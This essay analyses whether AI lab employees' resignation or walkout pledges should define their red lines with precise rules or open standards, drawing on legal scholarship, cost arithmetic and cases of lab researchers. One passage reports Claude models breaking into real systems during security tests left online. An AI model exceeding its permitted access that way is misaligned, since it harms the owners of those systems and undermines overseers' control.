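# Rules versus standards in drafting red lines for AI lab employee commitments

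## What is an employee red-line pledge, and what are rules and standards?

An employee red-line pledge is a shared commitment by employees of an AI lab to take a stated action if the lab does a stated thing. The action could be resigning, stopping work or speaking out in public. AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The "red line" is the conduct the employees want to prevent, such as releasing a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon, with no safeguards to stop that use.

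A red-line pledge is a response to how little leverage one employee has. Suppose a researcher joins a lab because of its safety commitments and privately resolves to quit if the company drops them. If the company does, one resignation is unlikely to reverse the decision, and it ends whatever influence the researcher had inside. Staying and promising to quit next time is not much better, because managers have now seen one red line crossed without consequence. A few hundred colleagues who had all made the same promise in advance would be harder to ignore, provided they agreed on what they had promised.

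Whoever drafts a pledge has to choose between describing the red line with a precise rule ("releases a model scoring above X on test Y") and an open standard ("deploys recklessly"). Legislators make the same choice when they write a statute, and legal scholars have worked out the drawbacks of each option in some detail.

### The parts of a pledge

A hypothetical pledge might read, "If the company releases a model that scores above 80 percent on test Y, and at least 200 of us have signed, I will resign within 30 days." The people who sign it are the signatories. The trigger, the condition that obliges them to act, is the release of a model above that score. The promised action is resignation within 30 days. The pledge also sets a minimum number of participants, 200. A minimum is optional, but few people would want to sign a pledge that might leave them resigning alone.

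The organizers need a way to confirm that signatories work where they claim to, and signatories need a way to withdraw, at least when they change employer. The promised action needs a deadline and a clear description, or signatories will do different things when the pledge is triggered. Most of the difficulty is in drafting the trigger, which has to describe future events at a company that may not want anyone to conclude that they have happened.

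The promised action also limits which triggers make sense. Many lab employees hold unvested equity, sometimes worth millions of dollars, which they forfeit if they resign, and some have visas that depend on the job. Managers will not believe that employees would give these up over a minor breach, so a trigger for resignation has to describe something serious. But if the trigger is too serious, the damage will already have happened by the time it is met, and a mass resignation will change nothing. A pledge to make a public statement can have a much lower trigger.

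### Two designs, and no adopted pledge

Two designs have been under discussion in 2026. One is a common resignation agreement, in which employees would all sign the same text promising to resign if the company crossed one of the listed red lines. They would make the text public so that the employer could see it. Management can weigh a single agreement with 300 names on it, but would learn little from 300 private resolutions with slightly different conditions. A third party could keep the names confidential and tell the company only how many people had signed. It could also decide whether the company had crossed a line, though this would mostly shift the problem of interpreting the text from the employees to the third party.

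An employee red-line pledge looks a lot like a union. But US labor law obliges employers to bargain only over wages, hours and working conditions, and a lab's decisions about what to build and release probably don't fall under any of those.

The exact wording of the red lines is the most important part of the resignation agreement, but so far nobody seems to have supplied it. This is understandable, because people who worry about AI disagree about which risks are serious, and so about which conduct should make them quit. They can also expect an employer to look for loopholes in whatever text they agree on.

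The other design avoids the difficulty by basing its trigger on the number of signatories instead of lab conduct. Under *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, signatories would stop work that advances AI capabilities for at least K months once at least N employees at every frontier lab had signed the same statement. The proposal does not set N or K, and suggests surveying lab employees to find out whether they would accept any version. It tentatively counts seven frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would verify each person's employment, keep names confidential until the count reached the threshold, and publish running totals without the labs' names so that signatories could see when the threshold was close. One reader replied that the trailing labs were only two to five months behind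 the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join.

A pledge triggered by a head count leaves little to argue about, because the number of signatures has either reached N or it hasn't. A company also cannot avoid triggering it by adjusting a release. But such a pledge has no red line. It would take effect even in a month when every lab behaved well, if enough people signed, yet not during a disaster if the count at one lab was one signature short. It also gives an employer nothing to refrain from, so it cannot deter any particular act.

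The pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* is still somewhat vague about the promised action. Walking away from one's work can mean a vacation, a sabbatical, unpaid leave, a walkout against company policy, or coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety projects. Signatories would keep the pledge whether they spent the K months on vacation or at the office doing safety research that later improves the company's models.

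As of early December 2026, no group of lab employees appears to have adopted a red-line pledge of either kind. A secret pledge could exist, but it could not influence an employer that didn't know about it. Employees have signed letters and organized, but each of these efforts lacks some part of a pledge. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not promise to take any action themselves, and no event would oblige them to act.

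Military work has produced something closer to an employee pledge. In February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US government over military limits. The letter tested whether staff could get their own employers to adopt similar red lines, which the companies would draw and keep. In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged researchers who put safety first to leave now, without specifying an event that should trigger their departure.

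The closest thing to an agreed red line is at Google DeepMind's London office, where 1,200 employees will soon vote on a union. As Fortune (2026) reported in May, the drive followed Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter during the backlash. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) traces much of the impetus to the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. The organizers want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, including work on technology that may enable governments to kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. The agreement would permit employees to refuse such work, whereas a pledge would oblige them to.

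### Rules and standards

A rule is a trigger whose content the drafters fix in advance, so applying it requires only a finding of fact. A standard is a trigger written in evaluative terms, and people settle its content only when they apply it to an event. In the usual example, "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, because a police officer with a radar gun can apply it without any view about safe driving. "Do not drive unreasonably fast" is a standard, because somebody has to decide after the drive what speed was reasonable on that road in that weather. The legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by whether people give a law its content before or after someone acts.

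Written as a rule, the trigger for the biological weapons red line might be "The company releases a model that scores above 80 percent on test Y", where test Y is a public exam in laboratory virology. Written as a standard, it might be "The company recklessly deploys a model that could help someone make a biological weapon." Signatories can check the rule against a published score. To apply the standard, they have to decide how much help counts and what precautions a careful company would have taken, and they have to do this after the release, with their own jobs at stake.

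Suppose the company releases a model that scores 84 percent, but only to forty vetted hospital laboratories and with filters that block dangerous requests. The release triggers the rule, although hardly anyone would say the company had crossed the red line. A trigger is over-inclusive when it covers conduct its drafters did not mean to cover.

Suppose instead that the company's model scores 77 percent, that anyone can download it and remove the safeguards, and that it gives excellent guidance on the practical steps test Y leaves out. The rule does not apply. A trigger is under-inclusive when it misses conduct its drafters meant to cover.

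The 80 percent rule covers some harmless releases and misses some dangerous ones, and moving the threshold reduces one fault by worsening the other. Lowering it to 75 would cover the downloadable model, along with more harmless releases like the one to the hospitals. If it were raised to 90, the rule would exclude the hospital release but miss more of the dangerous models.

The standard could give the right answer in both cases, since "recklessly" refers directly to what the drafters care about. That depends on the signatories, who may misjudge the facts or divide evenly on the answer. People who apply a standard therefore also make errors of over- and under-inclusion, but nobody can find those errors by reading the text beforehand, as they can with the 80 percent rule.

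If a pledge's trigger is over-inclusive, signatories may have to give up their jobs over something minor. They also lose the threat of resignation, since they can resign from a company only once. An under-inclusive trigger mostly helps the employer, who can point out that the staff chose the line and the company did not cross it.

Few real triggers sit purely at one end. Even "releases" has a soft edge, because signatories could argue over whether access for ten selected customers counts as a release. The DeepMind organizers' demand, as Steinhorn summarizes it, is uneven in the same way. "Indiscriminately" calls for a judgment about how a military chooses its targets. "Surveillance", with no qualifier, would on a literal reading take in a health agency that tracks flu cases, which is presumably not what the organizers have in mind. (These are a journalist's words. Contract language would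 probably be tighter.)

### Precise is not the same as detailed

People often run two distinctions together. Whether a trigger is precise or vague depends on how much judgment it takes to apply. Whether it is simple or complex depends on how many conditions and exceptions it has. The two vary independently, as four invented triggers show:

| | Precise | Vague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Simple** | The company releases a model that scores above 80 percent on test Y. | The company deploys recklessly. |
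| **Complex** | The company releases a model to 100 or more customers and it scores above 80 percent on test Y, or the company lets anyone download a model and it scores above 60 percent. | The company releases a model with significant dangerous capabilities, and its testing was inadequate, its outside review was not meaningful, its safeguards were not appropriate to the risk, or it gave too little weight to the objections of its safety staff. |

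The added complexity helps the precise trigger give the right answer in both earlier cases, since the forty hospital laboratories fall below 100 customers and the downloadable model, at 77 percent, is well above 60. It works because the drafters anticipated those two circumstances. In a circumstance they had not anticipated, the longer version would fail just as easily as the short one.

The long, vague trigger is more likely to mislead. It is the most detailed of the four and looks carefully drafted, but six of its expressions require judgment: "significant", "dangerous", "inadequate", "meaningful", "appropriate to the risk" and "too little weight". The detail does tell signatories which topics to look into. But anyone deciding whether the trigger has fired must still answer nearly every question that "recklessly" would have raised, and can now disagree with a colleague on several separate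 points. Drafters can easily write a trigger like this if they respond to complaints about vagueness by adding clauses.

Open wording lets signatories disagree in good faith about whether the trigger has been met, so several hundred people who promised to act together can end up deciding separately. If the wording is precise, an employer can work out how to stay just outside the trigger. Precise wording also goes out of date, because a test score that singles out a dangerous model this year may describe every new model, or none that matters, a year later.

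## How does legal theory choose between them, and does it hold without a court?

Legal scholars have argued over these drawbacks for decades, usually with courts in mind. Two US Supreme Court cases about drivers and trains illustrate the dispute. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if a driver at a railroad crossing could not otherwise tell whether a train was dangerously near, he had to stop and get out to look. In 1934 the Court heard a case in which boxcars blocked the driver's view at a crossing. Getting out to look would have helped little, because a train could arrive in the time it took to climb back into the truck. Justice Benjamin Cardozo limited Holmes's rule and let a jury decide whether the driver had been reasonably careful.

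Under Holmes's rule, every driver knew what to do, even at crossings where doing it was pointless. Cardozo's standard could fit any crossing, but drivers would learn what they should have done only when a jury decided the case after a collision.

### Arguments for each form

In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy traced the choice between rules and standards to a moral disagreement. People who favor individualism, the view that everyone may pursue their own interests within known limits, tend to argue for rules. People who favor altruism, which asks each party to make some sacrifice for the other, tend to argue for standards such as good faith. Kennedy also gave an example of how a rule can produce the wrong result. If the law refuses to hold immature people to their contracts and sets the age of majority at 21, some mature twenty-year-olds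 will be unable to make a binding contract, and some immature adults will be bound by theirs.

In *Rules and Standards* (1985), Pierre Schlag was more skeptical of the debate. Schlag reduced every legal directive to a trigger and a response, and thought the stock arguments for writing directives as rules or as standards largely cancel out. For instance, a rule's certainty deters people from crossing the line, but it also shows them how close they can safely get.

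The philosopher of law Frederick Schauer argued that a rule has force only if people follow it even when it serves its purpose badly. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because dogs annoy diners. A manager who admits a quiet dog because it annoys nobody has stopped applying the ban and started deciding case by case what is annoying. Following the rule even in such cases takes the decision away from the person applying it, which is useful if that person is likely to be biased or in a hurry.

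Signatories would face the same choice as the manager if a lab released a model to forty vetted hospitals and the model scored 84 percent, above the signatories' 80 percent limit. If they excuse the release because it is harmless, they have turned their rule into a standard, and the lab will expect them to excuse later breaches too.

Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) collects the objections to rules. Rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover, they become outdated as circumstances change, and anyone who wants to get around one can see exactly how. Sunstein described several forms between rules and standards, and did not conclude that standards are better.

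Kevin Clermont reviewed this literature in *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020) and concluded that no rule exists for choosing between rules and standards. He quotes another legal scholar, Russell Korobkin, who thought that academics could probably do no more than give lawmakers a set of factors to weigh, which is itself a standard.

### Kaplow's cost model

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) made the choice between rules and standards easier to analyze by asking how much work it takes to determine what a law requires. With a rule, the legislature does this work once, before anyone acts. With a standard, each person who wants to obey the law has to do it, and then so does whoever judges them.

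Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply to show why rules cost more to write than standards. To write a rule, the legislature has to commission studies of which substances are hazardous, and at what level, and then publish a list. If it chooses a standard instead, it can forbid "hazardous" releases and skip the studies for now.

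Once the law is in force, however, standards take more work to understand and apply than rules do, and that work is repeated each time the question comes up. Under the rule, a factory manager with a drum of solvent to get rid of can look it up on the list. Under the standard, the manager has to find out how dangerous the solvent is and then guess how a court would see it. If the case reaches court, the judge has to do much of the same work again.

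Kaplow also expected rules to produce better behavior. More people will consult a law that is easy to read, and their conduct will be closer to what the legislature wanted. Managers with a harmless chemical will go ahead instead of holding back out of caution, and managers with a dangerous one are less likely to assume that nobody will object. Rules can produce better behavior even if courts apply the standard with great subtlety, because people can't act on distinctions they didn't predict.

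The choice then depends on how often the law will be used. A rule takes more work to draft than a standard, but the legislature does that work once, and the rule saves effort each time someone consults or applies it. Rules are best for conduct that is common and much the same each time, such as the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, where many small businesses face the same question and few could research it alone. For a rarely used substance, working out every permitted method of disposal in advance may be a waste of effort, because most of the situations will never arise.

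Kaplow warned against measuring frequency by the number of court cases. A clear rule may guide countless people who never go near a court.

The difference between rules and standards is also a matter of degree. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a certain government study of dangerous chemicals, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a list of banned chemicals. In Kaplow's analysis, the wording of a law matters less than how much people can know about what it prohibits before they act.

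### An illustrative calculation

For a pledge, one line of arithmetic captures most of these costs:

total cost = drafting + (signatories × cost of understanding) + (expected disputes × cost of deciding)

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a rule takes 400 hours to draft, because the organizers have to pick a test, defend a threshold and define "releases". Each signatory needs one hour to understand it, and a dispute over whether the lab has met it takes 20 hours to settle. A standard takes 40 hours to draft, but each signatory needs four hours to think through what "recklessly" covers, and a dispute takes 300 hours, or ten hours for each of 30 people. The organizers expect an even chance of one dispute over the pledge's life.

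| | Rule | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | 400 | 40 |
| Understanding, per signatory | 1 | 4 |
| Deciding, per dispute | 20 | 300 |
| **Total with 500 signatories** | 910 | 2,190 |
| **Total with 50 signatories** | 460 | 390 |
| **Total with 500 signatories and four versions of the rule** | 3,610 | 2,190 |

With 500 signatories, the rule takes 400 + 500 + 10 = 910 hours, and the standard takes 40 + 2,000 + 150 = 2,190. With 50 signatories, the standard takes slightly less time, at 390 hours against 460, because the rule's extra drafting saves time for fewer readers. The two forms take the same time at about 73 signatories. More disputes would favor the rule at any number of signatories. If the 50 signatories expected to argue over ten releases, the total would be 650 hours under the rule and 3,240 under the standard.

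The result for 500 signatories reverses if the rule goes out of date. If the pledge goes through four versions, each taking 400 hours to draft and one hour for each signatory to read, the total is 4 × 900 + 10 = 3,610 hours, well above the standard's 2,190. On these figures, the rule still takes fewer hours than the standard after one revision (1,810) but not after two (2,710).

This comparison probably makes the standard look better than it is, because replacing an old threshold should take less work than choosing the first one. If each of the three revisions took 100 hours to draft and half an hour for each signatory to read, the rule would take 1,960 hours in total, again less than the standard. Kaplow pointed out that the content of a standard can also change, without any announcement, which makes it harder to predict. If all 500 signatories spent an extra hour on each of three occasions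 reconsidering what "recklessly" means for the latest models, the standard would take 3,690 hours. That is slightly more than the four versions of the rule would take even if each revision needed as much work as the first version.

Many signatories would never spend the four hours. In Kaplow's model, people work out what a law means only when it seems worth the effort, and a busy engineer may well sign before thinking about what counts as recklessness. The standard would then look less burdensome, but only because signatories would not know what they had promised.

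On the other hand, the time signatories did spend working out what a standard means might do some good. Seana Shiffrin (2010) argues that the opacity of standards is often a virtue, because it leads citizens to deliberate about morality. Signatories who discussed the standard might find that they disagree about what counts as reckless, and they would be better off knowing that before they signed.

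It is also unclear where real figures would come from, an objection Eric Posner made to Kaplow's model in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*. To choose between a rule and a standard, a legislature needs to know how likely the conduct is to cause harm, how much harm it would do, and what enforcement would cost. An inquiry thorough enough to establish this would also show what the rule should contain, so the legislature might as well write the rule. A quicker inquiry could waste money, but finding out whether it would takes another inquiry, and so on without end. Posner observed that legislatures mostly avoid the problem by imitating earlier laws, but the organizers of the first red-line pledge will have no earlier pledge to imitate.

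The hours are a small part of what is at stake. The difference between 910 and 2,190 hours is about two and a half hours per signatory, while some signatories could forfeit millions of dollars by resigning. A group that resigns by mistake, or fails to resign when it should, loses far more than it could save on drafting. For a pledge, the more important part of Kaplow's model concerns how people behave, which depends on whether they can tell in advance what the text requires.

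### What a court supplies

Kaplow thought some of this reasoning also applied to private arrangements, such as contracts and the internal organization of firms. But a pledge to resign is even less like a statute than a contract is, because a party to a contract can usually sue, while no court is likely to order anyone to quit.

Legal standards are less vague than they look because courts keep deciding cases under them. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to driving for generations, so a lawyer can look up how judges have treated worn tires or fog. Kaplow described precedent as partly converting a standard into a rule. A legislature that enacts a standard can expect judges to fill in the details case by case.

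A pledge has no judges and no precedents. It may also be used only once, because the people who would apply it a second time will have resigned. If signatories take 300 hours to decide what "recklessly" means, their conclusion might help employees at some other lab, but it will do little for their own group. The calculation also depends on those 300 hours producing an answer. Without anyone whose ruling is final, the signatories could just as easily end up split 60–40.

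Even for courts, Kaplow doubted the common assumption that a standard gives more accurate results because whoever applies it can consider everything relevant. In an ordinary negligence case, the parties do not commission many expert studies, and the court does not spend months on every possibility. Signatories would have perhaps 30 days to apply a standard, working in the evenings.

If no one has the authority to rule on whether a threshold has been crossed, the question can stay unresolved. Fortune (2026) reported in July that several outside safety experts believed an episode at OpenAI may have crossed the "critical" threshold in the company's safety policies. At that tier, the highest-risk one, OpenAI has promised to pause development until it can build better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had reached the threshold. If a pledge had obliged OpenAI's staff to resign once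 the company passed "critical" without pausing, they would have had to decide whether to act on the outside experts' opinion without confirmation from OpenAI.

Even with precise wording, someone still has to establish that the lab released the model and what it scored, and the lab may have the only record of the score. But once that information is public, 500 people can accept it without each judging what a careful company would have done.

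I don't think Kaplow's advice about rare events favors a standard here, because counting the single use is wrong for the same reason that counting court cases is wrong.

 

A lab may release models many times a year, and each time hundreds of signatories, as well as the managers planning the release, have to ask whether it obliges the signatories to act. Releases are also fairly alike, since each involves a model, test results, customers and safeguards. Kaplow's reasoning favors a rule for such frequent, similar conduct, and a standard for things a lab might do only once, in a way nobody foresaw.

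### Two groups of readers

A judge who fines a driver for speeding loses nothing by doing so. Employees who sign a pledge have to judge their own lab, and if they decide it has crossed the line, they have to give up their jobs. If the pledge forbids a "reckless" release, for example, even an honest signatory with a mortgage has a reason to conclude that a release was careless but not quite reckless.

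A rule gives some protection against this. Clermont cites a talk by Anthony Casey, who described rules as a form of pre-commitment in which a government that commits itself to a strict law cannot later twist it in its own favor. Signatories need that protection mainly to stop themselves from twisting their own commitments.

The lab also has to believe the threat. If staff promise to resign when the lab acts "recklessly," a manager knows that several hundred people would each have to decide, within weeks, that the lab had been reckless and that they must resign. The manager may reasonably doubt that they will. A promise to resign over a score of 80 percent would be harder to dismiss, because staff would have little room to excuse themselves from keeping it.

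A clear line also helps the lab plan around it. Casey called evasion the flipside of pre-commitment, and Kaplow conceded that where people are trying to evade the law, as with taxes, more detail can make evasion easier and some uncertainty may be desirable.

Tax authorities can ask a court to disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except to avoid tax, but signatories have no such remedy. Suppose a lab trains its model to score 79 percent on test Y while leaving its dangerous abilities intact. Signatories could declare that this counts as 80 percent, but they would be rewriting the trigger after the event, and colleagues who did not want to resign could fairly object that they had never agreed to the change.

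The lab has to read the pledge to be deterred by it, so the organizers cannot make the text clear to the signatories but unclear to the lab. Ideally it would be both, because clarity would help the signatories act together and uncertainty would keep the lab well away from the red lines.

### Promises that no court enforces

People keep many promises that no court enforces. Posner's examples include cattle ranchers who help each other maintain fences, and diamond dealers who refuse to do business with anyone who has cheated. These arrangements have to overcome the temptation to break the promise, and so does a pledge to resign. Each signatory does better by staying at work whatever the others do, because one more resignation makes little difference if everyone else resigns and is useless if nobody else does.

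Repeated dealing can enforce promises without a court. The diamond dealers will meet again, so one who cheats today loses future business. A walkout is closer to a single transaction, although AI research is a small field, and people who broke a public promise would keep running into colleagues who had kept it. That only works as a punishment if everyone can see who broke the promise. A signatory who is still at work on day 31 has plainly broken a pledge that uses the 80 percent rule, but if the pledge uses the word "recklessly" instead, the same person can say, perhaps sincerely, that the release did not qualify. Posner cautioned that the theory is less conclusive when there are more than two players and their information is imperfect, and both are true of a pledge.

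People also cooperate to show others that they are reliable. A merchant who puts a deal in writing makes it harder to lie about the terms later, which gives the other side a reason to trust him. Signing a pledge could serve the same purpose. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, which proposes the common resignation agreement, treats a large number of signatures as a costly signal that a lab's employees care about safety. But someone who doesn't intend to resign can sign a vague pledge at little risk, and Posner noted that a signal everyone sends carries no information. A precise trigger makes it riskier to sign insincerely.

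Some conventions need little enforcement. People drive on the right because everyone else does, and a driver who switched would crash. A pledge is somewhat similar for signatories who are willing to resign as long as 200 others do, because they mostly need to treat the same event as the trigger. A published test score makes that easy, but a widely reported disaster would work equally well.

Open wording can also make people more cautious than they need to be. Posner expected people to follow a rule to the letter, sometimes defeating its purpose, but to overcomply with a standard. Posner counted this against standards, because people end up conforming to whatever they imagine the state wants instead of pursuing their own goals. Signatories, however, might welcome the same caution in a lab. Posner's example, which comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is Soviet motorcyclists. Helmets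 came only from the West, and the government ran a campaign that portrayed wearing them as a kind of imperialism. No law banned helmets, yet by the early 1960s riders were wearing them only at night. Kaplow described a milder version in negligence law, where doctors who are unsure how much care is enough may practice overly defensive medicine. (Kaplow added that great uncertainty can also lead people to take too little care.)

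A lab might likewise stay well away from anything its staff could call reckless. But the Soviet state could deprive a rider of an education or a good job, and it could act without first getting several hundred officials to agree. A lab that expects its staff to split over the word "recklessly" has little reason to overcomply. Vague wording can frighten an employer only if the employer believes the signatories will act, and vagueness makes that harder to believe. The evidence is also thin. Posner described the points in the essay as speculative, with "none of them strongly supported", and they concern states and merchants, not employees threatening to quit.

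### Which of Kaplow's results survive

Kaplow's claim that rules are easier to understand than standards holds without a court, and it probably matters more for a pledge than for a law. A driver can obey a speed limit without caring how other drivers read it, but a signatory has to understand the trigger and be confident that several hundred colleagues read it the same way, or risk resigning alone.

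The claim that people follow clear commands more closely than vague ones holds for signatories, but only partly for the lab. A lab that takes the pledge seriously will follow a precise text more closely, but its managers have no obligation to respect the purpose behind the text, and no court can make them.

Frequent, similar events still favor a rule, provided that the drafters count releases rather than walkouts. The advice to use a standard for rare and varied events is weaker without a court. A legislature that enacts a standard leaves the hard question to a judge who will know more about the facts and has no personal stake in the answer, whereas the organizers of a pledge would leave it to employees who could lose their jobs. The organizers may still need a standard, because nobody can write a precise rule for an event they have not imagined, but it is unlikely to save them much trouble.

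Kaplow's account of precedent does not apply to a pledge that takes effect only once, because no precedent can build up. This removes one of the main reasons legislators have for tolerating vague wording. Posner suggested that legislators also write standards on controversial subjects so that courts take the political blame for a wrong answer. Organizers who cannot agree on a threshold may be tempted to do the same and settle for "recklessly". The signatories would then have to resume the argument after the release and finish it within 30 days.

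## Why would signatories disagree about whether an open-worded trigger has fired?

Suppose a pledge obliges signatories to resign if their lab carries out a "reckless deployment". The lab then releases a model, and two honest signatories who have read the same documents disagree about whether they have to resign. They could disagree about what "reckless deployment" means, how dangerous the model is, what benefits could justify the danger, or what the lab did. Better drafting can prevent only some of these disagreements.

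### What "reckless deployment" leaves open

American criminal law usually treats people as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In ordinary speech, the word often just means "very careless". Managers who sincerely trusted a bad safety test would not be reckless in the legal sense, but many of their employees would still call them reckless. "Deployment" is unclear too. Labs can use a model internally before selling it, and a signatory who worries about AI escaping human control may fear internal use more than public release.

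Signatories who agree on how to define a trigger can still disagree about the size of the risk. Suppose two signatories think a release is reckless if it has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a large number of people. One puts the chance at one in a hundred and the other at one in a million, and there may be no test to show who is right.

Experts disagree widely about the danger of AI in general. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Others put it far lower, and some at effectively zero, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. These estimates cover a whole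 technology over many years. Signatories would have to estimate how much a single release adds to the danger, which is probably harder.

Signatories could also disagree about a model's benefits. A model might speed up medical research, but the benefit that comes up most inside labs is that somebody worse would otherwise get there first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described former colleagues who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will take their place if they stop.

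Two signatories who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether a release is reckless if only one of them accepts the argument about competitors. That signatory can justify almost any release, as long as a rival is close behind.

The facts can also be unclear, even to the lab. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems on three occasions, during security tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that the company first described these as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic changed its diagnosis in about two months, even though it had far better access to the evidence than most signatories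 would have. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, while Hubinger and others saw possible early signs of catastrophe.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, also in September 2026, shows that two people can agree on a lot and still reach different conclusions. Coxon had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human.

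Hubinger replied publicly, "Jacob is correct here", and gave his 10 percent estimate. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. But he stayed at the company, which he believed was trying its best, and he considered the risk from existing models low.

They may not have disagreed much about what Anthropic had done so far. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. They seem to disagree mainly about whether a company acts responsibly if it does its best while racing to build something it can't yet control. According to a similar account in The Next Web, both men think the danger is real, and each had to decide whether the fear of handing the lead to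 a less careful rival was a good enough reason to keep working.

If Coxon and Hubinger had both pledged to resign once Anthropic "acts irresponsibly", Coxon would have resigned, and Hubinger could have stayed without breaking his word as he understood it. If the trigger had been "recklessly deploys a model", perhaps neither would have resigned, since Hubinger thought the current models low-risk and Coxon objected mostly to where the company was heading. This is guesswork, because neither had signed anything and people leave jobs for many reasons. Benton, who shares their fears, made a third choice and left to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems.

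### Readings that suit the reader

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity two months before any of it would have vested. Most people would find that hard, and their reluctance may lead them, without their noticing, to see a reckless release as merely careless.

Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, tested something close to this. Each participant chose between a fairly even division of money with another person and a less generous one that also made the recipient's payment depend on a lottery with a 50 percent chance. Some participants knew the lottery's odds. For others the odds were ambiguous, although the actual distribution of outcomes was identical.

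Although people normally dislike unknown odds, participants chose the unfair division more often when the recipient's odds were ambiguous, and they overestimated what the recipient would get. *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley and Weber, 2005), an earlier version of the work, found that the bias persisted even when participants could earn money by being accurate.

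The experiment tested ambiguous odds rather than ambiguous wording, and the sums involved were presumably tiny compared with the value of a career. But judging odds is a large part of deciding whether a release was reckless, so the result is fairly directly relevant to disagreements about risk.

The bias disappeared when participants had to stick to the attitudes toward ambiguity they had shown before they had anything to gain, which suggests a partial remedy. Organizers could ask people to judge a dozen invented releases before they sign. Someone who had called one of them reckless would then find it harder to excuse a similar real release later.

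Lab employees can say that AI in general might cause extinction and still keep their jobs, but under a pledge they would have to give up those jobs if they concluded that a particular release was reckless. Self-interest clearly doesn't stop them from admitting that AI is dangerous. Marks wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are, and senior people presumably hold the most equity.

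### What precise wording settles

Drafters can answer some of these questions before anyone signs. Compare three triggers:

| Trigger | Meaning | Size of the risk | Benefits | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company recklessly deploys a model. | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| The company releases a model that is more than 1 percent likely to kill a million people, whatever its benefits. | Mostly settled | Open | Settled | Open |
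| The company releases a model that scores above 80 percent on test Y. | Mostly settled | Settled by the drafters | Settled by the drafters | Open, but narrower |

Signatories would find the middle trigger nearly as hard to apply as the first, even though its number makes it look precise. Nobody can measure a model's chance of killing a million people, so two signatories with different views about AI would estimate it differently, just as they would disagree about what counts as "reckless".

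The third trigger uses a measurable score in place of the risk itself. The drafters decide in advance how dangerous a score of 80 percent is and whether any benefit could outweigh that danger.

Signatories could still disagree about facts in all three. A lab might run test Y several times, with and without safeguards, or test a version that it changes before release, so staff on different teams could believe different things about the score. A single document could settle that dispute, but no document could settle whether beating a less careful competitor counts as a benefit.

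### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft, which could both afford good lawyers, spent years with a contract that depended on an open term. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its technology to Microsoft, but only what fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes how Microsoft's commercial rights would have ended once OpenAI achieved AGI.

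OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying this definition would have to decide what counts as "highly" autonomous, and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposing interests in the answer, because Microsoft stood to lose rights that OpenAI would get back.

The next version set a dollar threshold. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under the companies' 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This was firmer, but it measured something very different from the original idea, since a product could earn a fortune without outperforming people at most work. It also still required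 judgment, because whether a system is able to earn $100 billion is a forecast, and the companies could have disagreed about it long before any system had earned that much.

OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that the company had reached AGI, so the companies had also changed who would decide. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments would last until the panel had verified it. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged.

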